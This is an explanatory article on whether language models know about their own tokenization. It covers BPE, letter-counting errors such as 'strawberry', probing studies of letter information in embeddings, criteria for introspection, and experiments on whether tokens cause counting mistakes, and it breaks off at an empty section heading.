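# Language models' awareness of their own tokenization

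## Tokens, letters and the kinds of knowledge a model could have of them

A large language model is a program that writes text in small pieces called tokens, each time choosing a likely next token given everything before it. A token is often a whole word and often only part of one, and the model handles it as a number. Before text reaches the model, a separate, fixed program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens and looks up the number of each. People who use assistants such as ChatGPT type letters and get letters back, so they never see this step.

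Tokenization became widely known because models that could write working programs miscounted the r's in "strawberry", misspelled words on request and got long sums wrong. People, and the models themselves, usually explain these errors by saying that the model receives text in chunks, while the task requires letters or digits. An assistant that replies "I read tokens, not letters" may have some access to how it takes in text, or it may be repeating a sentence that is common on the web. The sentence can also be true but unrelated to the mistake.

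### How text becomes tokens

Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data-compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted to machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). Translation systems at the time had a fixed vocabulary and handled words outside it poorly. BPE instead starts from single characters and merges those that most often appear next to each other.

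Sennrich and colleagues give a toy example with the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The algorithm first splits each word into characters, with a dot marking the end of the word. It then counts every pair of neighbouring symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats the counting and merging. Several pairs tie at two occurrences, so the first choice is arbitrary. Sennrich and colleagues begin with "r" and the dot.

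| Merge | New symbol | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | l o w · / l o w e s t · / n e w e r · / w i d e r · |
| 1 | r· | l o w · / l o w e s t · / n e w e r· / w i d e r· |
| 2 | lo | lo w · / lo w e s t · / n e w e r· / w i d e r· |
| 3 | low | low · / low e s t · / n e w e r· / w i d e r· |
| 4 | er· | low · / low e s t · / n e w er· / w i d er· |

After the fourth merge, no pair occurs more than once. The vocabulary now holds the eleven original symbols (ten letters and the dot) plus four new ones. To tokenize new text, the program splits it into characters and applies the same merges in the same order. The word "lower", which was not among the four training words, becomes "low" and "er·".

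If we number the fifteen symbols in the order they were added, "low" is 14 and "er·" is 15, so the tokenizer turns "lower" into 14, 15. You can't tell from the number 15 that it stands for a string containing an r. That information is in the tokenizer's table, which the model doesn't receive.

Real tokenizers do the same thing on a much larger scale. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that they usually start from bytes, the computer's units of storage (one per English letter), and end with a vocabulary of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. A token averages about four bytes, according to the documentation of *tiktoken*, OpenAI's public tokenizer library. The blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* gives the best-known example. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and the model receives the numbers 496, 675 and 15717.

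That well-known split can vary with capitalization, spacing and the tokenizer used. OpenAI warns its users that "red", "Red" and "red" with a space before it are different texts and can get different tokens. In GPT-4o's newer tokenizer, "strawberry" with a space before it, as in the middle of a sentence, is a single token, number 101830. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) reports that "antidisestablishmentarianism" is six tokens for GPT-5, five for Gemini and Grok, and nine for the early Llama models.

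Tokenizers also split long numbers, and how they do it affects how well a model adds. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) documents that GPT-3's tokenizer had a token for 710 but none for 711, an accident of how often each number appeared in the tokenizer's training text. The tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. Writing the number with commas, as 8,302,080, makes the tokenizer group the digits from the right, as people do. The first two generations of Llama used one token per digit.

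### What reaches the model

The model first uses each token number to look up an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of values adjusted during training, and all later computation works on these lists. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings, so the lists carry a good deal of information about meaning, but they need not carry any about spelling. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, use the term "token awareness" for this knowledge of spelling, which a model may lack. Because a model learns to predict whole tokens, it isn't told directly how many r's there are in "str" and has to learn this from its training text, if it learns it at all.

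It is tempting to conclude that tokenization destroys the letters, and Zhang and colleagues do write of "information loss". Strictly, there is none. BPE is reversible: OpenAI lists this among its useful properties, and anyone with the vocabulary can turn 496, 675, 15717 back into "strawberry". Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, adds a short argument that counting letters does not even require putting the word back together. Write #r(x) for the number of r's in a string x. The tokens of a word, joined end to end, are the word, so the counts add up:

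#r(strawberry) = #r(str) + #r(aw) + #r(berry) = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3

Because the vocabulary is finite, a model could store the number of r's in every token and add up the numbers for the tokens in a word, without ever receiving the letters. Only experiments can settle whether a trained model has learned such a table and whether it uses the table when asked to count. Anyone who has the vocabulary can recover the letters from the tokens, but the model does not receive the vocabulary as part of its input.

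### Four things a model might know

The question "Does the model know about its tokenization?" combines several questions that have different answers. Here, "know" means only that the model reliably gives right answers.

| Kind of knowledge | Example question | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The general fact | Do you read letters or tokens? | How engineers built the system |
| The particular split | Which tokens make up "strawberry" in this message? | The output of the model's own tokenizer |
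| The forecast | If I ask you to count the r's in this word, will you get it right? | What the model does when someone asks |
| The explanation | You said two. Why? | An experiment on the cause of that error |

A model can learn from any introductory article that it reads tokens rather than letters, because this is true of nearly every chatbot. Such sources are less reliable for how a particular word is split, which varies with the model and even with a leading space. A model that had learned the split "str, aw, berry" from web pages would be wrong about itself if it ran on GPT-4o's tokenizer and the word appeared in mid-sentence.

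A model could reliably predict that it will miscount letters without understanding tokens or knowing why it miscounts, much as a person can know that they mix up left and right without knowing why. Explaining the error requires the most knowledge, because an explanation is a claim about the cause, and a fluent account of BPE is not evidence for that claim.

### Learned description and introspection

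A model could arrive at any of these answers in two ways. The first is learned description, in which the answer comes from articles about tokenizers in the training text, from developers training the model to describe itself in a certain way, or from the system prompt (the instructions a developer places before every conversation). The second is introspection, in which the model's self-report draws on its own internal state.

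In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gives four conditions for a model's report to count as introspective. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have produced a different description. The state must influence the report inside the model, not through the model reading back its own earlier output. And the model must in some way register the state before putting it into words, which Lindsey calls hard to demonstrate directly. Lindsey's example of an accurate but ungrounded report is a model calling itself "a transformer-based language model" because it was trained to. "I read tokens" is the same kind of report, so getting this general fact right is not evidence of introspection.

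Researchers disagree about what a model's self-report must satisfy to count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only that the report accurately describe an internal state and be caused by that state. When they asked Google's Gemini to write a poem and describe its creative process, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. They did not count this as introspection and attributed the claim to mimicry of human writers. They did accept a case in which Gemini judged, from the style of its own output, whether its sampling temperature (a setting for how random its word choices are) was low.

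Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, consider that too generous. Someone who looks at a thermometer and concludes that they have a fever has not introspected, since anyone in the room could have done the same. They require the model to have better access to its own states than a third party could get with the same amount of computation or less. When they repeated the temperature task on four models, all four nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the real setting. The models also judged their own temperature no better than other models could.

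Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) propose a related criterion in *Looking Inward*. A model introspects on a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger second model, given the first one's training data, does not. Their example "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" is probably not introspective if the training data included many corrections of the model's multiplication, because a second model could draw the same conclusion. The same doubt applies to "I may miscount letters" when the model's training text contains many jokes about models miscounting the letters in "strawberry".

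These definitions are hard to apply to tokenization. The tokenizer is outside the model, which receives tokens but has no internal access to the merge list. Anyone can run a public tokenizer on a sentence and get a perfect answer with very little computation, so under Song and colleagues' definition a correct report of an ordinary split would hardly ever count as introspection. Lindsey's grounding condition is more useful because an experimenter can change the split without changing the text. If the model's description changes to match, it depends on the tokens the model received. A model repeating what it has learned about a word would give the same answer both times.

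Without such a change, a good score is hard to interpret. Long and rare words tend to have more tokens, so a model could do fairly well by estimating a word's token count from its length and rarity. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the term "causal bypass" for reports that rest on signals that correlate with their subject but have no causal connection to it. They found that training a model on correct self-reports produces causal bypass, and that training it to report values the experimenters had altered gave more accurate introspection.

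### When tokenization is the right explanation

An attribution is the cause that a model or a person gives for an error. Judging whether an attribution is correct requires a standard that does not depend on how convincing it sounds, and the natural standard is counterfactual. "Tokenization caused this error" is correct if the error would tend to disappear when the model received the same text in units that expose the letters or digits, with everything else unchanged.

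The sequence a tokenizer normally produces for a text is its canonical tokenization, but the same vocabulary nearly always allows other ways to split the same string. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, give the example of "cat" with a leading space, which can be one token, a space and "cat", or smaller pieces still. At the extreme, character-level tokenization makes every character its own token, so "strawberry" becomes ten tokens. Zheng and colleagues gave models whole benchmarks in this form, and a different split improved the results on some letter and number tasks.

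"Tend to" is in the definition because models often answer with some randomness. Boman's version compares error rates:

Δ = (error rate with the usual input) − (error rate after the intervention)

Suppose a model miscounts the letters in a word in 60 of 100 tries when the word is split into its usual tokens, and in 10 of 100 when it is split into single letters. Then Δ is 0.5, and any one of the 60 errors is probably due to the tokens. According to Boman, a positive Δ shows that the error is sensitive to this change in tokenization, but not whether tokenization is the only root cause.

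It is hard to change the tokens while leaving everything else unchanged. Companies that sell access to closed models usually accept text and tokenize it themselves, so experimenters separate the letters instead, as in "s t r a w b e r r y". Boman points out that this changes the input string and should count as an aid to the model, not as the same text in different tokens. It also doesn't always give each letter its own token. Zhang and colleagues note that a space or comma often merges with the letter beside it, so they had to put every letter in quotation marks. Asking the model to spell the word out before counting changes even more, because each extra token it writes also gives it another round of computation. Singh and Strouse had the same problem with commas in numbers. To find out which difference mattered, they tried dollar signs and hash signs as separators and, in a separate test,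 padded the sums with extra tokens.

The test can also miss a real cause. Ordinary words rarely if ever appear as strings of single letters in training, so the unfamiliar input may cause errors of its own. When Zheng and colleagues tested models on character-level text, one kept about nine tenths of its normal performance and another only about six tenths. An error may also have two causes, each enough to produce it. A model that lacks the letters and also counts badly will still fail once it has the letters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes some forty years of debate that has cast doubt on every simple counterfactual analysis of causation. So a drop in errors is good evidence that tokenization caused them, while the lack of a drop is weaker evidence that it didn't.

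The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* distinguishes claims about how one variable affects another in general from claims that one particular event caused another. (Philosophers call the second kind "token causation", which is unrelated to a model's tokens.) The general claim "Tokenization makes letter counting harder" can be true even when the claim about a particular answer, "I said two because of tokenization", is false.

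In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families how often a letter occurs in a word, with one, two and three as equally frequent right answers. Accuracy was close to the 33 percent expected from random guessing, and the Qwen and Gemma models gave the same answer, usually "1", to almost every question. Yet the correct count could be recovered from the models' internal values in the early and middle layers, and a few components near the end suppressed it in favour of a wrong one. If such a model blamed its miscount on reading tokens, it would be describing its input correctly but could well be wrong about the cause. That would depend on whether the late suppression goes away when the model receives the letters one by one.

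## Spelling tests and probes of what models know about the letters in their tokens

Language models receive text as tokens rather than letters, but a model could still have learned which letters its tokens contain, much as people can spell a word they have only heard. Researchers test for this by asking models to spell words and by searching their internal representations for information about letters.

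### Letter information in the embeddings

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one property from a model's internal values. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained a separate probe for each letter of the alphabet to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contains that letter. Half of the tokens contained the letter, so guessing would be right about half the time. They kept forms of the same word, such as "dictionary" and "dictionaries", together in either the training data or the test data, so that the probe could not succeed by recognising a near-copy.

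As a control, Kaushal and Mahowald gave some probes random values in place of embeddings. These probes scored about 50 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs to 100. Real embeddings did better for every model, and the best, from the open model GPT-J, scored 93.7. That figure is probably too high. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, point out that it matches the original paper's graph only for the letter z, and that the average over all letters is lower. Their own probe got 88.0 percent right with GPT-J's embeddings, and 84.0 percent after they matched the lengths of tokens with and without the letter, since a long token is more likely to contain any given letter. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, reached 75.5 percent.

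A good deal of letter information is present before the model does any computation on the text. Kaushal and Mahowald's GPT-J probes found 95.2 percent of letters in first position and 94.5 percent in second, and they still beat chance ten letters into a token, so the information extends beyond initials, which a model might pick up from alphabetical lists. It is less clear whether models know the letters of common tokens better. Kaushal and Mahowald saw a slight tendency for their probes to do better on rarer tokens, while the earlier *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021), whose probe wrote out a token's whole spelling, recovered more from frequent ones.

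### How a model learns spelling from tokens

Grammar is one source from which models can learn about letters during training. About 12 percent of English words contain a "y", but 85 percent of adverbs do, so a model that has learned which tokens are adverbs has also learned something about which tokens contain a "y". To test how much grammar reveals about spelling, Kaushal and Mahowald trained probes on grammatical features alone. The better version scored 61.2, which is above chance but far below the score of the probes trained on GPT-J's embeddings. The letters "s" and "y" were among the easiest for it to detect.

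They also proposed that models learn spelling because tokenizers split related words in different ways. They give these examples from the GPT tokenizer:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| "dictionary" | d + ictionary |
| "dictionary" after a space | dictionary (one token, with the space) |
| "dictionaries" | d + iction + aries |
| "dictionaries" after a space | diction + aries |
| "dicionary" (a misspelling) | d + icion + ary |

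All of these mean nearly the same thing, but most share few or no tokens. A model could learn each equivalence separately, but if it learned how the tokens are spelled, it could handle all of them, along with splits absent from its training data. Kaushal and Mahowald estimated that a long word like this one, counting its variants and misspellings, is split into tokens in over 200 different ways in a large sample of web and book text.

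If they are right, a model should learn more about letters when words are split in more varied ways. They trained simple word embeddings on text in which some words were randomly given an alternative split, such as "schema + tics" for "schematics". The probe score rose from 63.2 with no random splits to 66.0 when 5 percent of words had one, then fell to 62.3 at 50 percent, probably because each token appeared too rarely. The result supports the idea, but the gain is small and comes from a much simpler kind of model than GPT-J, so it doesn't show how much large models rely on varied splits to learn about letters.

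Sato and Sasano trained small language models from scratch on altered text. In one version, they replaced every letter at random, so that "she" might become "xwe" in one place and "dmj" in another. This removes all trace of English spelling, so they expected the probe to score 50 percent, but it scored 58.2. The score fell to 50.0 when they used whole words as tokens instead of BPE tokens, so the extra information had to come from the tokenizer.

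Sato and Sasano's explanation rests on the fixed order of BPE merges. If "b" and "c" merge early, they usually end up inside the same token, so a token ending in "b" rarely comes before one beginning with "c". A model that learns which tokens follow which therefore learns something about the letters at their edges. To check this, Sato and Sasano built a tokenizer with their own merge rules and got 62.4 percent on the scrambled text. When they swapped the tokens at random, which destroyed the pattern left by the merge rules, the score dropped to 50.1 percent.

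In real English, spelling rules also help. Sato and Sasano cut words into pieces of three letters, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The probe was at chance (50.1 percent) for pieces that begin a word and reached 80.3 percent for later pieces, whose letters depend on what came before. Links between spelling and meaning, as in "slip", "slide" and "slope", added a few more points. Sato and Sasano could not rule out that models learn spelling more directly, from word lists and spelling rules in the training text, and they note that larger models may use other cues.

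### Spelling a word and changing its letters

A probe is separate from the model, so it may detect information that the model does not use. A more direct test is to ask the model to spell a word, writing each letter as a separate token. If the word is a single token in the input, the model can only get the letters from what it has learned.

It would be natural to expect a model that can spell a word to be able to edit it as well. Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024), in *CUTE*, found that this is often not so. They tested open models with 7 to 132 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts) on the 1,000 most frequent English words of at least three letters. Each prompt included four solved examples. *StochasTok* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, illustrates the tasks with the word "there":

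| Task | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Spell out "there" | t h e r e |
| Containment | Is there a "c" in "there"? | No |
| Insertion | Add "b" after every "e" in "there" | thebreb |
| Deletion | Delete every "e" in "there" | thr |
| Swapping | Swap "t" and "r" in "there" | rhete |

The models spelled very well. They did much worse when asked whether a word contains a given letter, where guessing is right 50 percent of the time, even though spelling out "t h e r e" is enough to check it for a "c". Inserting and swapping letters were harder still.

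Edman and colleagues could rule out that the models failed because they misunderstood the instructions. Nearly every task had a version with words in place of letters, such as adding "is" after every "the" in "the sky is blue", and the models did much better on these. Command-R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, scored 72.8 percentage points higher on inserting words than on inserting letters.

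They also replaced the words with random strings of consonants such as "fxqg". Tokenizers have no long tokens for such strings, so each token covered 1.6 letters on average, compared with 5.4 for ordinary words. The models did as well or better on the random strings in every task except joining separate letters into a string, where they sometimes wrote a real word instead, such as "conquer" for "c q n r w". These results fit the view that long tokens make the letters harder to work with, even for a model that can spell them. But random strings differ from words in more than their tokens, so this is not a clean test of cause.

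### Where the letters become available

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, examined the internals of four open models, each with about seven billion parameters, to see how they spell. The tests used only single tokens that begin a word and consist of at least five lowercase letters, including fragments such as "immedi", which gave 19,724 tokens for Llama 3. The model saw three examples of the form "hello : h e l l o" and had to continue the pattern. An answer counted as correct only if every letter was right.

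LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41 percent of its tokens correctly and Amber-6.7B 58.86 percent. Each model was tested on its own vocabulary, so the scores are not strictly comparable. All four models got the first letter right more than 94 percent of the time. They did worse with each later letter, but none fell below 70 percent even at the fifth. Token length made little difference.

Hiraoka and Inui then trained probes to identify the letter at a given position, which is harder than telling whether a letter occurs anywhere. The probes identified the first letter with over 80 percent accuracy from the embeddings of the three models with large vocabularies. Accuracy fell with each later letter, much faster than the accuracy of the models' own spelling. Probes on Amber's embeddings did poorly even on the first letter. This is compatible with the earlier probing results, because an embedding can contain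 fair evidence that "token" has a "k" without encoding that the "k" is the third letter.

The models must therefore get the order of the letters from later computation. A language model passes its lists of values through a stack of layers that each update them, and a mechanism called attention lets each position in the text draw on earlier ones. Hiraoka and Inui probed each layer at the point where the model was about to write the next letter. After "token : t o", for example, the probe had to identify "k". Accuracy was moderate in the early layers, usually dipped in the middle, and then rose sharply at what they call the breakthrough layer. In LLaMA3-8B, this layer was about 45% of the way through the network.

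High accuracy near the end is expected, because the model is about to output that letter. The position of the jump is more informative, because in every model except Amber, which again differed, it coincided with the layer that attended most to the original word token. This suggests that the model refers back to the word each time it writes a letter and works out which letter comes next. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that spelling out is a learned task, not a simple reading of stored letters, and that success at it need not carry over to reversing a word or inserting a letter. They did not test those tasks, but the CUTE results agree with them.

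### Practical tasks and longer reasoning

*SUBTOKENTEST* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) has 1,700 test items across ten tasks that are closer to ordinary use than adding extra b's to "there". They include masking digits in phone and card numbers, writing the complement of a DNA sequence, aligning the columns of a table and reading a game board drawn in text characters. One token can cover several squares of the board, which makes it hard to tell where a piece is.

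Of the nine models tested, those trained to reason at length before answering usually did far better if they were large. The table compares DeepSeek-V3 with its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's o4-mini at its low and high reasoning settings.

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a text from a log of keystrokes | 0% | 94% | 95% | 98% |
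| Find diagonal lines on a Gomoku board | 30% | 81% | 42% | 97% |
| Find differences between two character patterns (F1, maximum 1) | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Align the columns of a table | 41% | 24% | 34% | 59% |

The o4-mini columns are the best evidence that the reasoning itself matters, because they come from the same model. Hou and colleagues found that reasoning models often copy the input out character by character, which gives each character its own token, so the model no longer has to recall the spelling. This uses many tokens. On the Gomoku task, o4-mini used about 2,000 at the low setting and 13,000 at the high one. Some of the gain may come from the extra computation rather than the spelling. Table alignment remained hard for every model, including GPT-5, which aligned 36 percent of the tables.

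Longer reasoning often did not help small models. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output did worse on most tasks than the non-reasoning model of the same size. Hou and colleagues also controlled how long this model reasoned about the DNA, RNA and protein sequences, by cutting it off or by inserting "Wait" where it would have stopped. Its score rose as reasoning lengthened to about 2,000 tokens, then fell. This result comes from one small model on one task, and forcing a model to continue may harm its performance in ways that longer reasoning without intervention does not.

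### Models that receive letters and rebuild words

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines why models can cope with character-level tokenization. It found that models given letters one at a time largely turn them back into words instead of working with the letters directly.

They gave three open models multiple-choice questions on science and common sense, split into single characters. At each layer, they compared the internal values at every character with the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary and kept the five best matches. If a question contained the word "natural" and the token for "natural" turned up among these matches, it counted as recovered:

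recovery score = (canonical tokens recovered) / (different canonical tokens in the question)

The highest score at any layer ranged from 51 to 97 percent, depending on the model and the set of questions. The results for one set, ARC-Easy, were as follows:

| Model | Accuracy with usual tokens | Change with single characters | Highest recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
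| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

To test whether the model uses the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed them. At the positions of a word's letters, they subtracted the part of the internal values that pointed in the direction of that word's token. Accuracy dropped substantially when they did this from the early layers onward and hardly changed when they began in late layers. They also found that fewer words were recoverable at any depth when they blocked attention between letters of the same word in the first five layers.

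These interventions are good evidence that the models need the rebuilt words to answer such questions. The recovery score is a poor guide to a model's robustness, since Qwen has both the lowest recovery and the smallest loss in the table. Yang and colleagues found that recovery in early layers is associated with robustness within a model family, but they could not explain the differences between families. Their questions also depend on what words mean, so a model would need words to answer them anyway. The results do not imply that the letters are lost after the words are rebuilt, or that a model would rebuild words in the same way when asked about spelling.

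### A character count that nobody supplied

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, provides the clearest case of a model using facts about its tokens that it was never given. The paper examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line. Emails, computer code and court rulings in the training text often have a maximum line width, so a model has to predict the line breaks to predict such text well. When the researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model placed the breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

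Write c for the number of characters already in the line, n for the length of the next word with its space and punctuation, and w for the line width. The line should break when

c + n > w

In the main example, the line width is 50 characters, the current line already has 42, and the next word is "aluminum" with a full stop, which adds ten characters including the space before it. None of these three numbers is in the model's input. The word doesn't fit because it would bring the line to 52 characters, and the model predicts a line break.

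The model starts from the embeddings, which carry information about how many characters each token has. In the first layer, several attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) each attend to a different earlier stretch of the line. Roughly, they multiply the number of tokens by an average length of four characters, then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter. No single head produces a precise count, but five heads together account for 93 percent of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads across the first two layers account for 97 percent.

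The model estimates the line width in a similar way from earlier lines and stores it at the line breaks. Other heads compare this width with the current count. Each responds most strongly at a different distance from the edge, and their combined output indicates how many characters remain. Near the end of the network, the model combines this estimate with the length of the word it is about to write.

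To confirm that the model uses this count, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the values that represent 42 characters with the average values for other counts, and the prediction of a line break changed accordingly. They also disrupted the prediction by inserting "@@" into ordinary prose. Some of the counting heads respond to "@@" because it marks positions in files that list changes to code, and the insertion drew their attention away from the previous line break. Most other character pairs had only a moderate effect. Inserting "@@" also affected the model's answer when they asked it which of two pieces of text was longer, so its estimate of length can influence an explicit answer too.

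### Having letter information, using it and reporting it

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses token lengths well in a task that its training rewarded, but a model can have information about letters and still fail at a task that needs it. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) added information about each token's letters and their order to the embeddings of an 816-million-parameter model. The model got better at counting letters and at naming the letter in a given position, but it scored 0 percent on reversing words, the same as without the addition. For example, when asked to reverse "wheat", it wrote "wheat" instead of "taehw".

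Letter information that a probe finds is not necessarily knowledge the model has but leaves out of its answers. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes letter information stored with the word from a second signal that appears late in the network, after a question asks for that information. Only the second signal grows with model size. A probe placed just before the model's answer may detect either one, so the paper recommends measuring how much letter information can be recovered from the word alone before calling the result unexpressed knowledge.

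Using information about the letters in tokens and reporting on that ability accurately are separate skills. If LLaMA3-8B reported that it cannot spell because it receives no letters, it would describe its input correctly but underestimate its ability. Claude 3.5 Haiku can place a line break without being able to describe the attention heads that count the characters, just as people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. Good spelling also doesn't show that a model knows how the tokenizer split its input. "s t r a w b e r r y" is the right answer whether the word arrived as one token, three or ten, so a different kind of test is needed to find out whether a model can report token boundaries.

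## Experiments on whether tokenization causes letter-counting errors

When a language model miscounts letters, it may explain that it reads tokens rather than letters. Researchers disagree about whether this causes the error. Some found that models count far better when every letter has its own token. Others found no improvement, or found that errors depend on how often a letter repeats and hardly at all on the tokens. The findings differ partly because the experiments changed different things and did not give the models the same opportunity to count.

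### Separating the letters

Zhang and colleagues argue that even a model that can count perfectly will fail if it lacks "token awareness", their term for knowing which letters a token contains. For example, a model that doesn't know that "str" contains an r will miscount the r's in "strawberry" from the first token. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on random strings of a's and b's in four formats. The model either answered immediately or followed a prompt to write a running count after each letter. The table gives the percentage of strings in which the model counted the a's correctly, with 1,000 strings for each range of lengths.

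| Format | 10–20 letters, at once | 10–20 letters, running count | 30–40 letters, at once | 30–40 letters, running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abbab | 30.1 | 45.7 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| a b b a b | 46.2 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| a, b, b, a, b | 56.0 | 55.4 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| "a", "b", "b", "a", "b" | 50.7 | 96.8 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

Without separators, each token usually contains two to four letters. Of the three separators, only quotation marks put each letter in its own token.

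When the model kept a running count, separating the letters with quotation marks cut the error rate on short strings from 54.3 to 3.2 percent. On long strings, separating the letters raised accuracy only from 6.4 to 7.9 percent when the model had to answer at once, and a running count on the plain string lowered it to 2.0 percent. The two changes together raised accuracy to 56.1 percent. The tokens and the lack of room to count were each enough to make the model fail, so an experimenter who removed only one of them would have concluded that it didn't matter.

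Zhang and colleagues attribute the need for a running count to these models' fixed number of layers, which limits how many counting steps a model can take before it answers. Writing the count down lets the model carry the result of one step into the next.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model from Anthropic, showed the same pattern when it kept a running count. On long strings, it counted the letter "a" correctly 50.6 percent of the time without separators and 91.4 percent of the time with commas. Accuracy was slightly lower with quotation marks, at 87.3 percent, perhaps because they made the reasoning too long.

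The direction of the errors also fits the tokenization account. When GPT-4o mini got a long plain string wrong, it always counted too few a's, as expected if it missed letters inside tokens such as "abaa". But tokens can't explain why, in the same study, the models counted rare letters more accurately than common ones even when each letter had its own token. In strings of 80 to 100 letters with quotation marks, the model counted z correctly 61.6 percent of the time and e 51.9 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that common letters carry more unrelated meaning ("a" is also a word), which makes them harder to pick out.

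These experiments show that tokenization can cause large errors. They are less informative about "strawberry", because a random string of a's and b's has no spelling that a model could have learned. Uzan and Pinter (*CHARBENCH*, 2025) also object that separators add noise, lengthen the input and make it unlike the models' training text.

### The same word in other tokens

An experimenter with access to a model's input can bypass the tokenizer and supply single-letter tokens without changing the text. Two groups tried this on letter counting and got different results.

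In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma (2024) tested models on 500 English words, splitting each word into single letters but leaving the rest of the question in its usual tokens. The models did about as well as they did with normal tokenization, or worse. Xu and Ma also tried other changes to the words, such as shuffling the letters or putting dashes between them, and none helped every model. They concluded that the tokenization explanation is false.

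That conclusion is too strong, because unfamiliar tokens or poor counting ability can hide a real effect. Most of the models in the study counted badly. With their usual tokens, Llama 3 got 34.6 percent of the letter counts right and DeepSeek V2 got 27.2 percent, compared with 82.4 percent for GPT-4o.

Xu and Ma also tested two other popular explanations. One is that models have seen too little text in single characters to reason about letters. They gave the models film reviews written character by character and asked whether each was positive or negative. Accuracy fell only slightly, which they took as evidence that the models can reason about characters. But a model can judge a review by turning the characters back into words, and Yang and colleagues' experiments on word recovery showed that models largely do this. The result is therefore weak evidence about letter counting. Xu and Ma had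 more direct evidence against the other explanation, which comes from theoretical work on transformers and holds that words with many different letters are the hardest. With word length held constant, GPT-4o and Llama 3 did no worse as the number of different letters grew. They did get worse as words grew beyond about ten letters.

Zheng and colleagues used the same method as Xu and Ma, with new tokens for an unchanged text, and found an improvement. They took 1,001 tokens of five to ten letters from the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and asked how often the most common letter occurs in each. Normally the model receives such a string as one token. When they gave it the input in single characters, accuracy rose from 66.5 to 73.5 percent. As a share of the original errors, the improvement is

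(33.5 − 26.5) / 33.5 ≈ 0.21

so about a fifth of the errors went away. In whole numbers, the model made about 335 mistakes with the usual tokens and 265 with single characters. The difference of 70 is a net figure. If some answers changed from right to wrong, then more than 70 of the original errors disappeared.

The seven-point gain in letter counting may understate the effect of tokenization, because the model was not trained on character-level input and generally performs worse on it. On 20 general benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B kept 79.4 percent of its normal performance with character-level input. Its score on CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and letter editing, fell from 68.0 to 52.7, even though the new tokens exposed every letter. The model also tends to treat words split into unusual tokens as misspellings.

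If the format turned the same share of otherwise correct answers into errors in letter counting as it did on the general benchmarks, accuracy with equally clear but familiar letters would be roughly 93 percent (73.5 / 0.794), and tokenization would account for nearly four fifths of the original errors. This assumption is doubtful, since those benchmarks mostly depend on the meaning of words and letter counting does not. But without a measurement of how much the format lowers letter-counting accuracy, the experiment is compatible with tokenization causing anything from a fifth to a large majority of the original errors.

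There are also reasons to think that the gain has other sources. A word in eight tokens gives the model eight positions at which to compute instead of one, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation. Character-level input also raised accuracy from 68.6 to 82.9 percent when the model had to choose the right description of a piece of computer code. That task doesn't ask about letters, so single characters may help in more ways than by exposing letters to count. (Zheng and colleagues found a still larger gain for sums when they regrouped the digits.)

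Several differences could explain why Zheng and colleagues saw an improvement and Xu and Ma did not. Zheng and colleagues chose strings that are normally a single token, where the new tokens add the most information about spelling. Many ordinary words are already split into several tokens. Zheng and colleagues also asked about the most common letter, whereas Xu and Ma asked about a random one. Finally, Llama-3.1-8B already counted much better than most of Xu and Ma's models, so it may have made better use of the letters. Neither study tests which of these differences matters.

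### Which words models get wrong

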